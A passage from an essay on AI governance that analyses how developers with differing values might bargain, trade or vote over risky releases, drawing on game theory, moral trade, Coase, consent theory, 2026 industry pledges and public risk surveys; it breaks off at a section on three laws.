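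The advice to conform survives a conflict of values, but its original justification doesn't. Bostrom and colleagues recommend conformity because it lifts the unilateralist's curse, meaning that it removes any expected excess or shortage of initiatives. They favour a majority vote partly because it in effect follows the median estimate, so one extreme estimate can't decide the outcome. They also argue that people with different moral theories could accept such a rule, some as a moral principle in its own right and others as a guide to serving the common good. All of this assumes that a step makes a single true contribution to the common good, and that a group will misjudge that contribution less often than its most optimistic member.

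Five companies considering a step worth −1 on average illustrate the difference. If they differ only through error, a majority vote makes all of them better off by the goal they share. If they differ only in values, the result depends on which company one asks:

| | Average result if anyone can act alone | Average result under a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Differences are all errors: every company | −0.58 | −0.03 |
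| Differences are all values: a typical company | −0.46 | −0.01 |
| Differences are all values: a company that rates the step −1 | −0.50 | −0.01 |
| Differences are all values: a company that rates the step +0.5 | +0.50 | +0.06 |

A company that doesn't know how it will rate future steps has a good reason to accept the vote, because the vote protects it against what the others might do. But a company that already rates this step at +0.5 expects to lose 0.44 by its own values if it accepts, and it has no errors for the vote to correct. If it also expects to favor most future steps more than the others do, the protection is worth little to it.

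Bostrom and colleagues raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, as an objection to their own principle of conformity. Most people with access to the papers presumably didn't think that leaking them would serve the common good, so Ellsberg would have stayed silent if he had imagined a vote among them and followed the result. Bostrom and colleagues reply that a wider group of voters might have supported him, and that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures. If his colleagues judged the effects of a leak better than he did, their reluctance was a reason to hesitate. But if they simply put more value on secrecy and loyalty, their reluctance was no evidence that he was wrong, and conforming would have meant acting on values he rejected.

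Fairness could justify conformity without any claim about errors. Bostrom and colleagues briefly raise this idea with an example of five nations that could each carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to vote and accept the result, while the fifth wants a vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. They suggest that it might be unfair to let the fifth nation vote, because it would influence the others' decisions without giving up any of its own freedom. By the same reasoning, a company that benefits when others accept the votes they lose owes it to them to accept the votes it loses, whether they disagree about facts or values. The argument is weaker for a company that never agreed to the arrangement or that expects to lose nearly every vote.

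Avoiding conflict is another possible reason. Bostrom and colleagues mention that when a step can be undone, people who disagree may waste resources in a tug-of-war. Companies with different values might likewise spend heavily on blocking or outracing one another, and new evidence about the risk would not make them stop. Even a company that expects to lose a vote may prefer losing it to a long fight. How much it should concede depends on what it would spend on the fight and what it could expect to win. Cedar, which stands to lose 0.44 by complying, might reasonably ask the others for something in return.

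## Bargaining between developers with different values

A company that holds back because it has lost a vote gives up something it values and gets nothing in return. The companies that want the delay could instead pay it to wait. Such a deal can leave both sides better off by their own values, even if neither changes its mind, because one side cares more about the delay than the other does.

Suppose two developers, Alder and Cedar, agree on all the facts, and Alder wants Cedar to postpone a release by up to three years. In money terms, each year of delay is worth 4 to Alder and costs Cedar 1. A three-year delay is therefore worth 12 to Alder and costs Cedar 3, which gives them a combined gain, or surplus, of 9. Both would be better off if Alder paid Cedar any amount between 3 and 12 for the full delay.

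In 1950 the American mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose among such deals. Work out what each party gains compared with having no deal, multiply the two gains, and pick the deal with the largest product. If Alder pays Cedar a total of *T*, the product is

(12 − *T*) × (*T* − 3)

The product of the two companies' gains is largest when *T* is 7.5, or 2.5 for each year of delay, and each company then gains 4.5. Nash's rule doesn't need a common unit for the two companies' values. If Alder measured its gains in units half the size, every product would double, and the same deal would still have the largest product. But averaging Alder's and Cedar's values gave different answers on different scales.

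The companies agree to three years of delay only because each year is worth more to Alder than it costs Cedar. If the three years were worth 4, 2 and 0.5 to Alder, they would agree to only two. If delay cost Cedar 5 a year, Alder couldn't offer enough to buy any.

### What happens if the talks fail

The disagreement point is what each party gets if bargaining fails. So far it has been zero for both companies, because Cedar would release its system at once and no money would change hands. A better fallback for either company moves the split in its favour.

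| If the talks fail | Alder's fallback | Cedar's fallback | Alder pays | Alder ends with | Cedar ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar releases at once | 0 | 0 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Cedar releases at once and gets an investment worth 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| A regulator imposes one year of delay | 4 | −1 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| A regulator imposes three years of delay | 12 | −3 | 0 | 12 | −3 |

Cedar waits three years in every row, and the fallback affects only who pays for it. (Some models of bargaining give an outside offer less influence. If Cedar could take the investor's 3 only by walking out for good, Alder might not believe the threat while it was offering 4.5.)

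Sometimes two developers cannot agree on any price. Suppose Alder wants a permanent ban on AI that could replace humanity, and would pay up to 50 for it. Elm hopes that conscious machines will one day fill the galaxy, and would not accept a permanent ban for any sum. They might still agree on a temporary limit. Three years are a tiny part of the future Elm hopes for, so it might accept a three-year limit for a small payment.

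### Moral trade

A party to a bargain can offer something other than money. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes exchanges that are possible because the parties have different moral views. In one example, Victoria cares most about animal suffering and Paul about global poverty. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Neither would have done this without the deal, and both think it makes the world better.

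People who want opposite things can trade too. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. The donations would largely cancel out, so the two agree to send all $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both support. The deal can still benefit both of them if they disagree about some facts. Suppose each believes that their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each then expects the two donations to have the same net effect as $500 for their own side. They should still trade if each thinks a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign. Companies that lobby for and against limits on AI could make the same arrangement and spend the money on safety research that both want.

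Few markets for such trades exist. During the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites matched voters in different states who wanted to swap votes, and a federal appeals court later ruled that this was legal. Before the 2012 election, a site called Repledge planned to cancel out donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity. The site closed before making any trades, after the Federal Election Commission split 3–3 on whether to allow the plan.

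Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria needs to know that Paul isn't eating meat in secret and that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway, which he may not know himself. Contracts and inspections can help her check what Paul eats, but not what he would have eaten without the deal. A company that accepts money to postpone a release raises the same doubt if its system was already behind schedule.

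### Compromise in place of a fight

Rivals can also gain by agreeing not to fight for complete control. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two groups racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, which the winner could use to impose its values on the future. One group wants to preserve wild ecosystems, and the other wants to end the suffering of wild animals. Each has a 50% chance of winning and rates victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each group.

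The ecologists may care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of insects, so a compromise could remove much of the suffering while keeping what the ecologists value most. If each side considers this 60% as good as winning, both get 60 for certain instead of the 50 they would expect from a race with even odds. The case for compromise is stronger if the race is dangerous. A 20% chance that it would destroy everything both sides care about would lower each side's expectation to 40, and even an equal split, worth 50 to each, would then be better than racing.

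These figures depend on each group's chance of winning. A group with a 70% chance expects 70 from a safe race, so it would reject a deal worth 60. Tomasik accepts that compromises favour the powerful and sees no way to avoid this.

Some values also leave less to gain from bargaining. If a group thinks that a brain twice the size would have four times the value, it would rather take a 50% chance of all the resources than half of them for certain. If all the resources would give it a value of 1, the gamble is worth 0.5, but half the resources are worth only 0.25. People may also treat a value as sacred and be insulted by an offer of money. Tomasik notes that they are more willing to trade one sacred value for another. A developer that regards the survival of humanity as sacred might therefore refuse money to end its opposition to a release, but drop a different demand if the other company guaranteed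 human control.

Bargaining would matter less if people's values were going to converge anyway. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue against expecting this in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*. Like Alexander, they think agreement today is a poor guide to what people would want if they had far more power. People with different ultimate goals can all want health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect prolonged moral reflection to drive those goals further apart.

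They don't think objective moral truths would solve the problem. People might find the truth alien, avoid learning it, or learn it without wanting to act on it. If there are no such truths, people who start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who agree that only happiness matters might disagree about which experiences are best.

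MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in trade. For example, people with ordinary moral views could keep the Milky Way, while those who want as much total happiness as possible could settle all the other galaxies within reach. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Alder and Elm might similarly agree that humans keep the Earth and conscious machines settle elsewhere, if Alder could be sure the machines would stay away.

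Such deals work best when the parties want different things. Two people who worship different gods may agree that worship matters most, but one temple can't serve both religions. Either of them could more easily make a deal with an environmentalist. Groups that always want more of the same resource also gain less from trade. Two successionists with rival ideas of the perfect machine mind might therefore find it harder to compromise with each other than with Alder.

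### Why deals fail

Fights usually cause losses on both sides, so a deal that avoids those losses should be possible. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states sometimes go to war anyway. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, the stronger has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. War is then worth 50 to the stronger state and 30 to the weaker one, so both would do better with any peaceful division that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70.

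Fearon considers three obstacles that could keep rational leaders from such a deal. The leaders may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, they may be unable to commit to the terms, or the thing in dispute may be impossible to divide. All three can arise between AI developers.

**Private information.** Suppose a year of delay costs Cedar either 1 or 3, and only Cedar knows which. Cedar will say 3 either way, since that could bring a higher payment. Alder thinks each figure is equally likely and can make one final offer. If it offers slightly more than 3 a year, Cedar will always accept, and Alder will gain about 1 a year. If it offers slightly more than 1, Cedar will accept only half the time, but Alder will gain about 3 when it does, for an average of about 1.5. Alder therefore makes the low offer, and half the time Cedar rejects it, even though a higher offer would have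 benefited both companies.

The same problem arises over safety evidence when two companies must both consent to a launch. Li and Xu (2024), in *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent*, study a case in which one party chooses a test, sees the result in private and can lie about it to the other. This party can be more believable when it knows less, and Li and Xu prove that it can do no better than a test with two results, one that leads it to propose the project and one that leads it to drop it.

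When Cedar alone knew the exact risk, Alder had to reject its advice to release. Suppose instead that Cedar learns from a test only whether the risk is below 8%, with every risk from 0% to 100% equally likely beforehand. After a pass, the average risk is 4%, which both companies accept. After a fail, it is 54%, which is too high for Cedar as well as Alder, so Cedar has no reason to lie. This works only if Cedar can't learn more about the risk than the test result.

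Better information about one's own interests can help as well. In Sorokin and Winter (2026), *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, two parties escalate a confrontation until one of them concedes or a disaster ruins both. The party that concedes gets 1, and the winner gets 1 plus the value of winning, which each party can only estimate for itself. Their formulas give these results if a party's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range:

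| Range of estimates | Average | Chance that someone concedes before disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.5 | 84% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 87% |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 79% |

When parties know more about what winning is worth, their estimates of its value cover a wider range but have the same average. Some parties discover that they have little to gain and concede early, which ends the confrontation for both. Higher stakes have the opposite effect. The parties in this model can only concede or continue, so the model doesn't show whether better information would also help them negotiate. It does suggest that companies racing to build AI would be safer if each had a realistic idea of what victory would bring, unless they learned that it would bring more than they had expected.

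**Commitments.** Alder might promise to pay Cedar 2.5 at the end of each year. At the end of the third year, Alder already has what it wanted and could keep that year's payment. If Cedar foresees this, it won't wait through the third year. The second year then becomes the last, so by the same reasoning Cedar won't wait through the second year, or then the first.

Ord suggests two solutions. If neither party knows when the arrangement will end, each has a reason to keep its word so that the other continues. They can also place money with a third party and lose it if they break the deal. Alder could deposit 7.5 at the start, and the third party could release a third of it after each year of delay. A court might also enforce a contract, although an agreement between competitors to slow down could break competition law.

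A deal that changes the parties' relative strength is harder to secure. Fearon argues that rational states fight preventive wars because of a commitment problem. A rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will hold it to that promise later, so the declining state may prefer to fight now. A leading developer might likewise refuse to wait if it thought its rivals would catch up and then break the agreement. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the argument to states, and concludes that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war over AI.

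**Indivisible goods.** Publishing a model is a yes-or-no decision. Fearon finds indivisibility the least convincing obstacle to a bargain, because parties can usually add a payment, link the dispute to another one, take turns or draw lots. Suppose two companies could work together on either company's favourite project. Compared with working alone, each would gain 3 from its own favourite and lose 1 from the other's. If they toss a coin to choose the project, each can expect to gain 1. But the loser of the toss would then do better working alone, so the companies still need a way to hold each other to the result.

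### Holdouts and threats

A deal becomes harder to reach as more companies have to join it. Suppose three companies are about to release similar systems, and Alder gains 12 only if all three wait. Waiting costs each company 3, or 9 in total, which leaves a surplus of 3. If all four split it equally, Alder pays each company 3.75 and everyone gains 0.75. But each company knows that the deal fails without it. If each demands the 7.5 that Cedar got when it was the only company that had to wait, the total is 22.5, and Alder refuses. Even demands of 4.5 each would total 13.5, which is more than Alder gains.

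A company may also refuse to join an agreement because it gains more by staying out. If its competitors slow down, it can win their customers and still benefit from whatever safety the slowdown brings.

A more serious objection is that bargaining rewards companies for threatening to build. A company with no plans to release a dangerous system could announce one in the hope that Alder would pay it to stop. If Alder can't tell a bluff from a real plan, it may pay 7.5 for a delay that would have happened anyway, and other companies will notice. Ord recognises this problem and gives the example of a person who starts eating meat in the hope that somebody will pay him to give it up. He thinks this could waste much of the benefit of moral trade but is unlikely to make trade harmful overall, since people would stop making offers if they strongly believed that the offers made things worse. But each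 buyer decides only about its own offer, so a payment could be worthwhile for Alder and still encourage new threats that other companies have to deal with.

MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish trades from threats by whether the person who receives a demand would have been better off if the other party had never existed. In their example, one person threatens to mistreat animals unless another, who cares about animals, hands over resources. They warn that carrying out even a few such threats could destroy much of the future's value, because many moral views give more weight to bad outcomes than to good ones.

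By this test even Cedar's honest deal resembles a threat. Without Cedar, Alder would have the delay for free and keep all 12, and with Cedar it ends up with 4.5. Cedar differs from an extortionist because it wants to release its system for its own reasons and would do so if nobody were listening. Whether it deserves payment depends on whether it had a right to release the system in the first place. If it needed permission, as in the last row of the table of fallbacks, Cedar would have to buy Alder's consent. Cedar would pay at most 1 a year and Alder would want at least 4, so the delay would go ahead without any payment. (People who aren't at the table have no say in either case, and only binding law can give them one.)

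### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Two parties may also accept a plan that neither would want if they agreed on the facts. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each rates winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and being killed at −5, so he will want to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six. Both men want to fight, and they can't both be right about their chances. If each puts his own chance at 85%, the average of their beliefs gives each man a 50% chance of winning, which would make the duel worth −2 to each of them.

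Economists often assume that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. They call this the Pareto principle. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) objects that the principle ignores people's reasons. He calls it spurious unanimity when people share a preference for different reasons, and argues that such agreement doesn't oblige anyone else to endorse the choice. His argument applies even if everyone is rational and has a coherent view, because the problem comes from how the views fit together.

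Developers with different risk thresholds could still agree on a release. Suppose Birch now puts the probability of catastrophe at 4% and Cedar puts it at 18%, each just below the company's own risk threshold. Both companies would then favour release.

| Value of release | If the risk is 4% | If the risk is 11% | If the risk is 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| By Birch's values | **+0.20** | −1.20 | −2.60 |
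| By Cedar's values | +0.80 | +0.45 | **+0.10** |

The companies base their votes on the figures in bold, which average +0.15. If they first average their risk estimates, they get 11%. Release is then worth −1.20 to Birch and +0.45 to Cedar, an average of about −0.38. A regulator who saw only two votes in favour would not know that Birch's vote depends on a risk estimate that Cedar thinks is far too low.

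This is why the companies should combine their beliefs separately from their values. The probability of catastrophe has a right answer, which they can approach by sharing evidence. There may be no answer that both accept to how much a catastrophe matters compared with success, so they need to compromise on that. If Birch and Cedar first agree that the probability is 11%, they discover that they disagree about the release and can bargain over it openly, whereas if they vote first, Birch gives its consent without getting anything in return.

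Gilboa and colleagues prove a theorem based on this idea, applying the Pareto principle only to choices in which everyone agrees on the probabilities of the relevant outcomes. If a society meets this condition, its values are a weighted sum of its members' values, and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. Earlier theorems also applied the principle to cases like the duel, and so had suggested that no reasonable rule could combine both values and probabilities.

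Averaging isn't always the right way to combine beliefs. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that this restricted principle can require a choice that every member would reject after pooling their private information. Suppose two companies with Alder's values both start at a 50% risk, and each runs its own independent test, which lowers its estimate to 10%. The average is 10%, so both would refuse to release. But the two tests together lower the risk to about 1.2%, and both would then want to release. Companies that can't agree on a single figure could keep a range. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes rules under which a group adds up its members' values but holds a set of probabilities, each built from the members' own. For Birch and Cedar, the set could run from 4% to 18%.

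Trade can still be acceptable when people's beliefs differ. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, observe that most people welcome trade based on different tastes, because tastes can't be wrong, whereas trade based on incompatible beliefs may mean that somebody has made a mistake. They propose endorsing a unanimous choice only if some shared belief could justify it for everyone. The duel fails this test because no single probability makes both men want to fight. Birch and Cedar's release passes because both would favour it at a shared estimate of 4%. A release can pass even if the shared estimate is wrong, so the test rules out bets like the duel but not a release that only an optimistic estimate can justify.

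### The pledges of 2026

AI developers made several public commitments in 2026 that resemble parts of a bargain. In February, Anthropic revised its policy on when to stop developing a model. It had promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new version, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

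The original promise gave competitors an advantage without requiring anything in return, since they could carry on while Anthropic waited. The new condition removes that advantage, but it isn't an offer. An offer to pause if rivals also paused would give them a reason to do so, whereas they can help to meet Anthropic's condition only by falling behind, which they don't want to do. No other company gave anything in exchange for the policy, and Anthropic could change it alone, as it had just shown.

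Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something closer to a collective deal on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged that OpenAI would match this commitment, while Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*

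The matching pledges come closest to an exchange, because each company lets outsiders see its work and can expect to learn something about its rival's. They could ease the problem of private information, since an evaluator inside a company is harder to mislead than a reader of its reports. They do less to solve the problem of commitment, because neither company promised the other that it would slow down, and neither can force the other to keep its evaluators or act on what they find. The main penalty for backing out is loss of reputation. Musk's post did not commit his own company to anything.

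Support for a slower pace could also be spurious unanimity. One executive might want to slow down because he fears a catastrophe, and another because his company needs time to catch up. Both would support a slowdown but disagree about how long it should last and who should slow down most.

Mark Zuckerberg didn't join them. Three days after Amodei's essay, he implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own over safety concerns. His remark alone doesn't show whether he thinks the danger is smaller, thinks companies can judge it for themselves, or wants a better deal before he agrees to anything. Whatever his reason, the other companies would take a greater competitive risk by slowing down without Meta than with it.

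On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. They cover how companies supervise themselves, not how fast they develop AI. The companies may have hoped that signing would spare them stricter rules. Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI, but such a vow is no more binding than the accord.

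The accord is voluntary and no court could enforce it, according to NDTV Profit's report on the signing, though Trump called it "morally binding". He said he would name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*. Clayton's appointment gives the companies an official to answer to but doesn't make their commitments legally binding.

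## Regulation when those at risk are outside the bargain

Even an enforceable contract between developers binds only the developers. Suppose Alder can block Cedar's release, both companies put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, and Cedar offers Alder a large share of the profits for its consent. Alder dislikes the risk but wants the money more, so it accepts. Both companies gain by their own values, and neither has made a mistake about the facts. But about eight billion other people will face the same 10% risk without being asked, and most of them will get no share of the profits.

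The risk to those people is an externality, and economists have long treated externalities as a reason for governments to tax or restrict an activity. Ronald Coase, a British economist, argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that private bargaining can sometimes solve the problem instead. In one of his examples, a rancher's cattle trample a neighbouring farmer's crops. If four steers destroy $10 worth of crops a year and a fence would cost $9, somebody will build the fence, the rancher if the law makes him pay for the damage and the farmer if it doesn't. The law affects only who pays, just as the fallback affected only who paid when Alder bought a delay from Cedar.

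Bargaining works when the two sides can do it cheaply. Coase stressed that they often can't, and he thought government regulation was most likely to help where a nuisance such as smoke harms many people.

With AI, everyone in the world is at risk. Say a year's delay would cost Cedar $8 billion, and each of the world's eight billion people would pay up to $10 for it. The delay is worth $80 billion to them, so a dollar from each would compensate Cedar. But one person's dollar wouldn't change the outcome, so each person does better by letting the others pay, and collecting the money might cost more than a dollar per person. Very poor people could offer little, even though their lives are equally at stake, and people who haven't been born could offer nothing.

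Giving everyone a right to refuse creates the opposite problem. Cedar would need eight billion people to consent, and if only one in a million refused at any price, there would be 8,000 vetoes.

### When damages exceed what a company can pay

Courts can also make a developer compensate everyone it injures, which gives it a reason to be careful without a regulator telling it how. But no company can pay more than it has, a difficulty that the economist Steven Shavell named the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

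Suppose a company worth $500 billion expects a release to earn it $100 billion in profit and provide $900 billion in benefits to the rest of the world. A catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage, about a year of world economic output. The risk threshold, *B* / (*B* + *L*), varies greatly depending on whose gains and losses it includes.

| Gains and losses included | *B* | *L* | Risk threshold |
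|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | $1 trillion | $100 trillion | 1% |
| The company's, if it can lose only what it is worth | $0.1 trillion | $0.5 trillion | 16.7% |
| The company's, if it could somehow pay for all the damage | $0.1 trillion | $100 trillion | 0.1% |

At a 10% risk, the company's expected gain from the release is $40 billion, while the expected loss to the world as a whole is about $9.1 trillion. A company that had to pay for all of the harm, as in the last row, would be too cautious, because it would receive only a tenth of the benefit.

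Governments sometimes require dangerous businesses to carry insurance, but no insurer could cover a $100 trillion loss. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that show a developer was running an uninsurable risk. The developer would then pay before a catastrophe that could destroy it or kill the people it would owe. But to set the damages, a court would have to estimate the probability of that catastrophe and put a dollar value on the harm, and a regulator has to make the same two judgments.

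### The argument from consent

Some people would object to a dangerous release even if the company could pay every claim. They think nobody may impose a grave risk on others and justify it with values those others reject. Cedar can tell people that the benefits justify a 10% risk, and Elm can tell them that conscious machines would live better lives than they do. Even if both companies have the facts right, neither has given people with different values a reason to accept the danger that is based on those people's own values.

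The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Elm could dismiss a preference for humans as prejudice, as Larry Page reportedly did, and so call objections based on it unreasonable. But most people would find it reasonable to object to being replaced.

Taken literally, a requirement of consent would forbid almost everything, including driving, since every driver endangers pedestrians without asking them. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has suggested that it can be acceptable to expose a person to a risk as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers expose one another to similar small risks, and nearly everyone benefits from roads. AI development fits Hansson's description badly, because a few companies can endanger everybody and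 hardly anyone can endanger them in the same way. Cedar might reply that everyone would share in the benefits of AI, but then it should be willing to guarantee them a share.

Delay also affects people who haven't agreed to it. A woman with a fatal illness might see a ten-year pause as a death sentence, imposed for the sake of values she rejects. Andreessen similarly calls slowing AI a form of murder. Defenders of consent can answer that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Anyone who rejects that distinction will conclude that neither launching nor waiting has everyone's consent. People could still ask for a say through a decision procedure they would accept even when they lost.

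### Who should decide

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a majority vote among the actors who could take the step, but they worry that such a vote favours enthusiasts. For example, suppose 100 organisations could each learn to build a dangerous system. Thirty think releasing it would be good, and all thirty build it. Of the seventy that disagree, only seven build it, perhaps to study the danger. A vote among the 37 organisations with a system would be 81% in favour of release, though only 30% of the original hundred support it.

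Bostrom and colleagues mention that the electorate could be widened to everyone competent to evaluate the step or to everyone it would affect. They don't choose between the two. They add that the group of actors able to take the step is at least easy to identify in many cases.

Whether a small expert group or a referendum should decide depends partly on whether developers disagree about facts or values. A researcher who has studied a system for months may be far better than the average voter at estimating the probability of a catastrophe, but that knowledge gives her no special claim to decide how much a catastrophe matters or whose lives are worth risking. The expert group may well do better if developers differ only through estimation error, but if they differ in values, the argument from consent favours giving a say to everyone the decision affects.

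The group at risk but outside the bargain is hard to define without taking sides. A person-affecting view would leave out people who don't yet exist, while someone who counts future generations would want them represented. Wales has a commissioner for future generations, who advises public bodies but can't overrule them. Elm might also want to count conscious machines.

In practice, much of the decision falls to existing governments. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that actors defer to laws and customs wherever doing so would remove the unilateralist's curse if everyone did it. They point out that national laws may not be enough, because the country that rates a step most highly is the one most likely to allow it. Five countries judging a harmful step independently would then be as likely to let it happen as five companies equally prone to error.

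### How much AI risk the public would accept

Surveys give some idea of what people would say if a government asked them. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians. Half would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. About 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if that cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support delays of 50 years.

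Because these questions specify the probabilities, the answers are better evidence of people's values than answers to a question about how dangerous AI is. They suggest that many people are far more cautious than they would be if they went by expected years of life. By Bostrom's simplest formula, an extra 20 years would justify a risk of up to 33%.

The ten-year delay gives a similar result. About 1% of people die each year, so roughly a tenth of those now alive would die before they could benefit, while the risk would fall by 4.5 percentage points. Someone who cared only about existing people and expected AI to cure ageing should reject that trade-off. The Australians who accepted it may care about more than the survival of people now alive, or they may not expect AI to save many lives.

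Noetel also reports that 94% of respondents expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, and he calculates that AI is at least 4,000 times more dangerous. We can learn less about acceptable risk from this comparison than from the question about delay, because the aviation figure comes from accident records while the AI figure depends on forecasts of an event that has never happened. Respondents also didn't have to weigh high safety standards against giving something up, as they did when asked about delay.

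Surveys of Americans show support for regulation but give less evidence of how much risk people would accept. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June poll of 1,007 likely voters in which majorities of both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults the previous autumn and reported that two-thirds thought advanced AI was likely to do significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards.

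People can want both AI and safeguards. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits, and respondents overall slightly preferred pursuing those benefits.

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled in May and June thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Perhaps many of those who expect extinction are resigned to it. Or they may not fully believe what they told the pollster, since people find it hard to put probabilities on events like this. In either case, a politician who looked only at voters' priorities would see little demand for action.

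Some heads of AI companies give high estimates too. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which asks how large a risk a benevolent planner would tolerate for faster growth, notes that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the probability of catastrophe at about 10–25% in interviews while continuing to develop AI. An Australian who would refuse a 1% risk can't attribute the executives' decision to continue to underestimating the danger. The executives may weigh the outcomes differently, expect much larger benefits than the survey offered, or think that their rivals would go ahead without them.

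### Estimating the risk and setting the limit

The public has a strong claim to decide how much risk is acceptable but may know little about how large the risk is. A government could therefore separate estimating the risk from deciding what to do about it. The US National Research Council described this division in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), often called the Red Book. Risk assessment uses the available facts to estimate what harm a hazard might do and how likely that harm is. Risk management decides how to respond, considering costs and social and political concerns. The council wanted agencies to keep the two clearly distinct but advised against giving them to separate organisations.

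For AI, experts would estimate *p*, the probability of catastrophe, and an elected body would decide the highest *p* to allow. Birch and Cedar similarly agreed on a risk estimate before bargaining over the release.

Philosophers of science have questioned whether the first task can be free of values. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

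The same problem arises in testing AI. Suppose half of all models are dangerous, and that on some test safe models score 50 on average and dangerous ones score 70, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. Somebody has to choose the highest score that counts as a pass.

| Highest passing score | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16% | 16% |
| 50 | 2.3% | 50% |

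No fact about the models determines the right limit. Alder would set it at about 45, and Cedar, which counts a catastrophe as a smaller loss, would set it at about 53. An evaluator who says only that a model scoring 50 "passed" has used a standard that Alder would reject.

The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses and can instead report probabilities and leave the decision to others. In the example, a score of 50 implies about a 12% chance that the model is dangerous. Alder and Cedar could both accept that figure and apply their own thresholds of 5% and 20%.

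Rudner anticipated this reply and thought that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct. The philosopher of science Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists face such choices long before they reach a conclusion. Her main case was research on whether dioxins cause cancer in rats. Pathologists examining the same rat liver slides disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting doubtful slides as tumours risks too much regulation, and counting them as healthy risks too little. An AI evaluator faces the same kind of choice when deciding whether an ambiguous transcript shows deception.

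In later work, Douglas argued that values may influence how much evidence a scientist demands but may not take the place of evidence. The Red Book had also acknowledged many places where science doesn't settle how an assessor should proceed, and it called for written guidelines on the choices to make there. An AI regulator could issue similar guidelines so that the public could see how evaluators treat doubtful cases. The distinction between assessing a risk and accepting it would still be useful, though experts would have to admit that their assessments include some value judgments.

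### Three laws

A law could combine an independent estimate of risk with a limit set by the legislature. Three laws on advanced AI, from the European Union, Illinois and New York, do not go that far.

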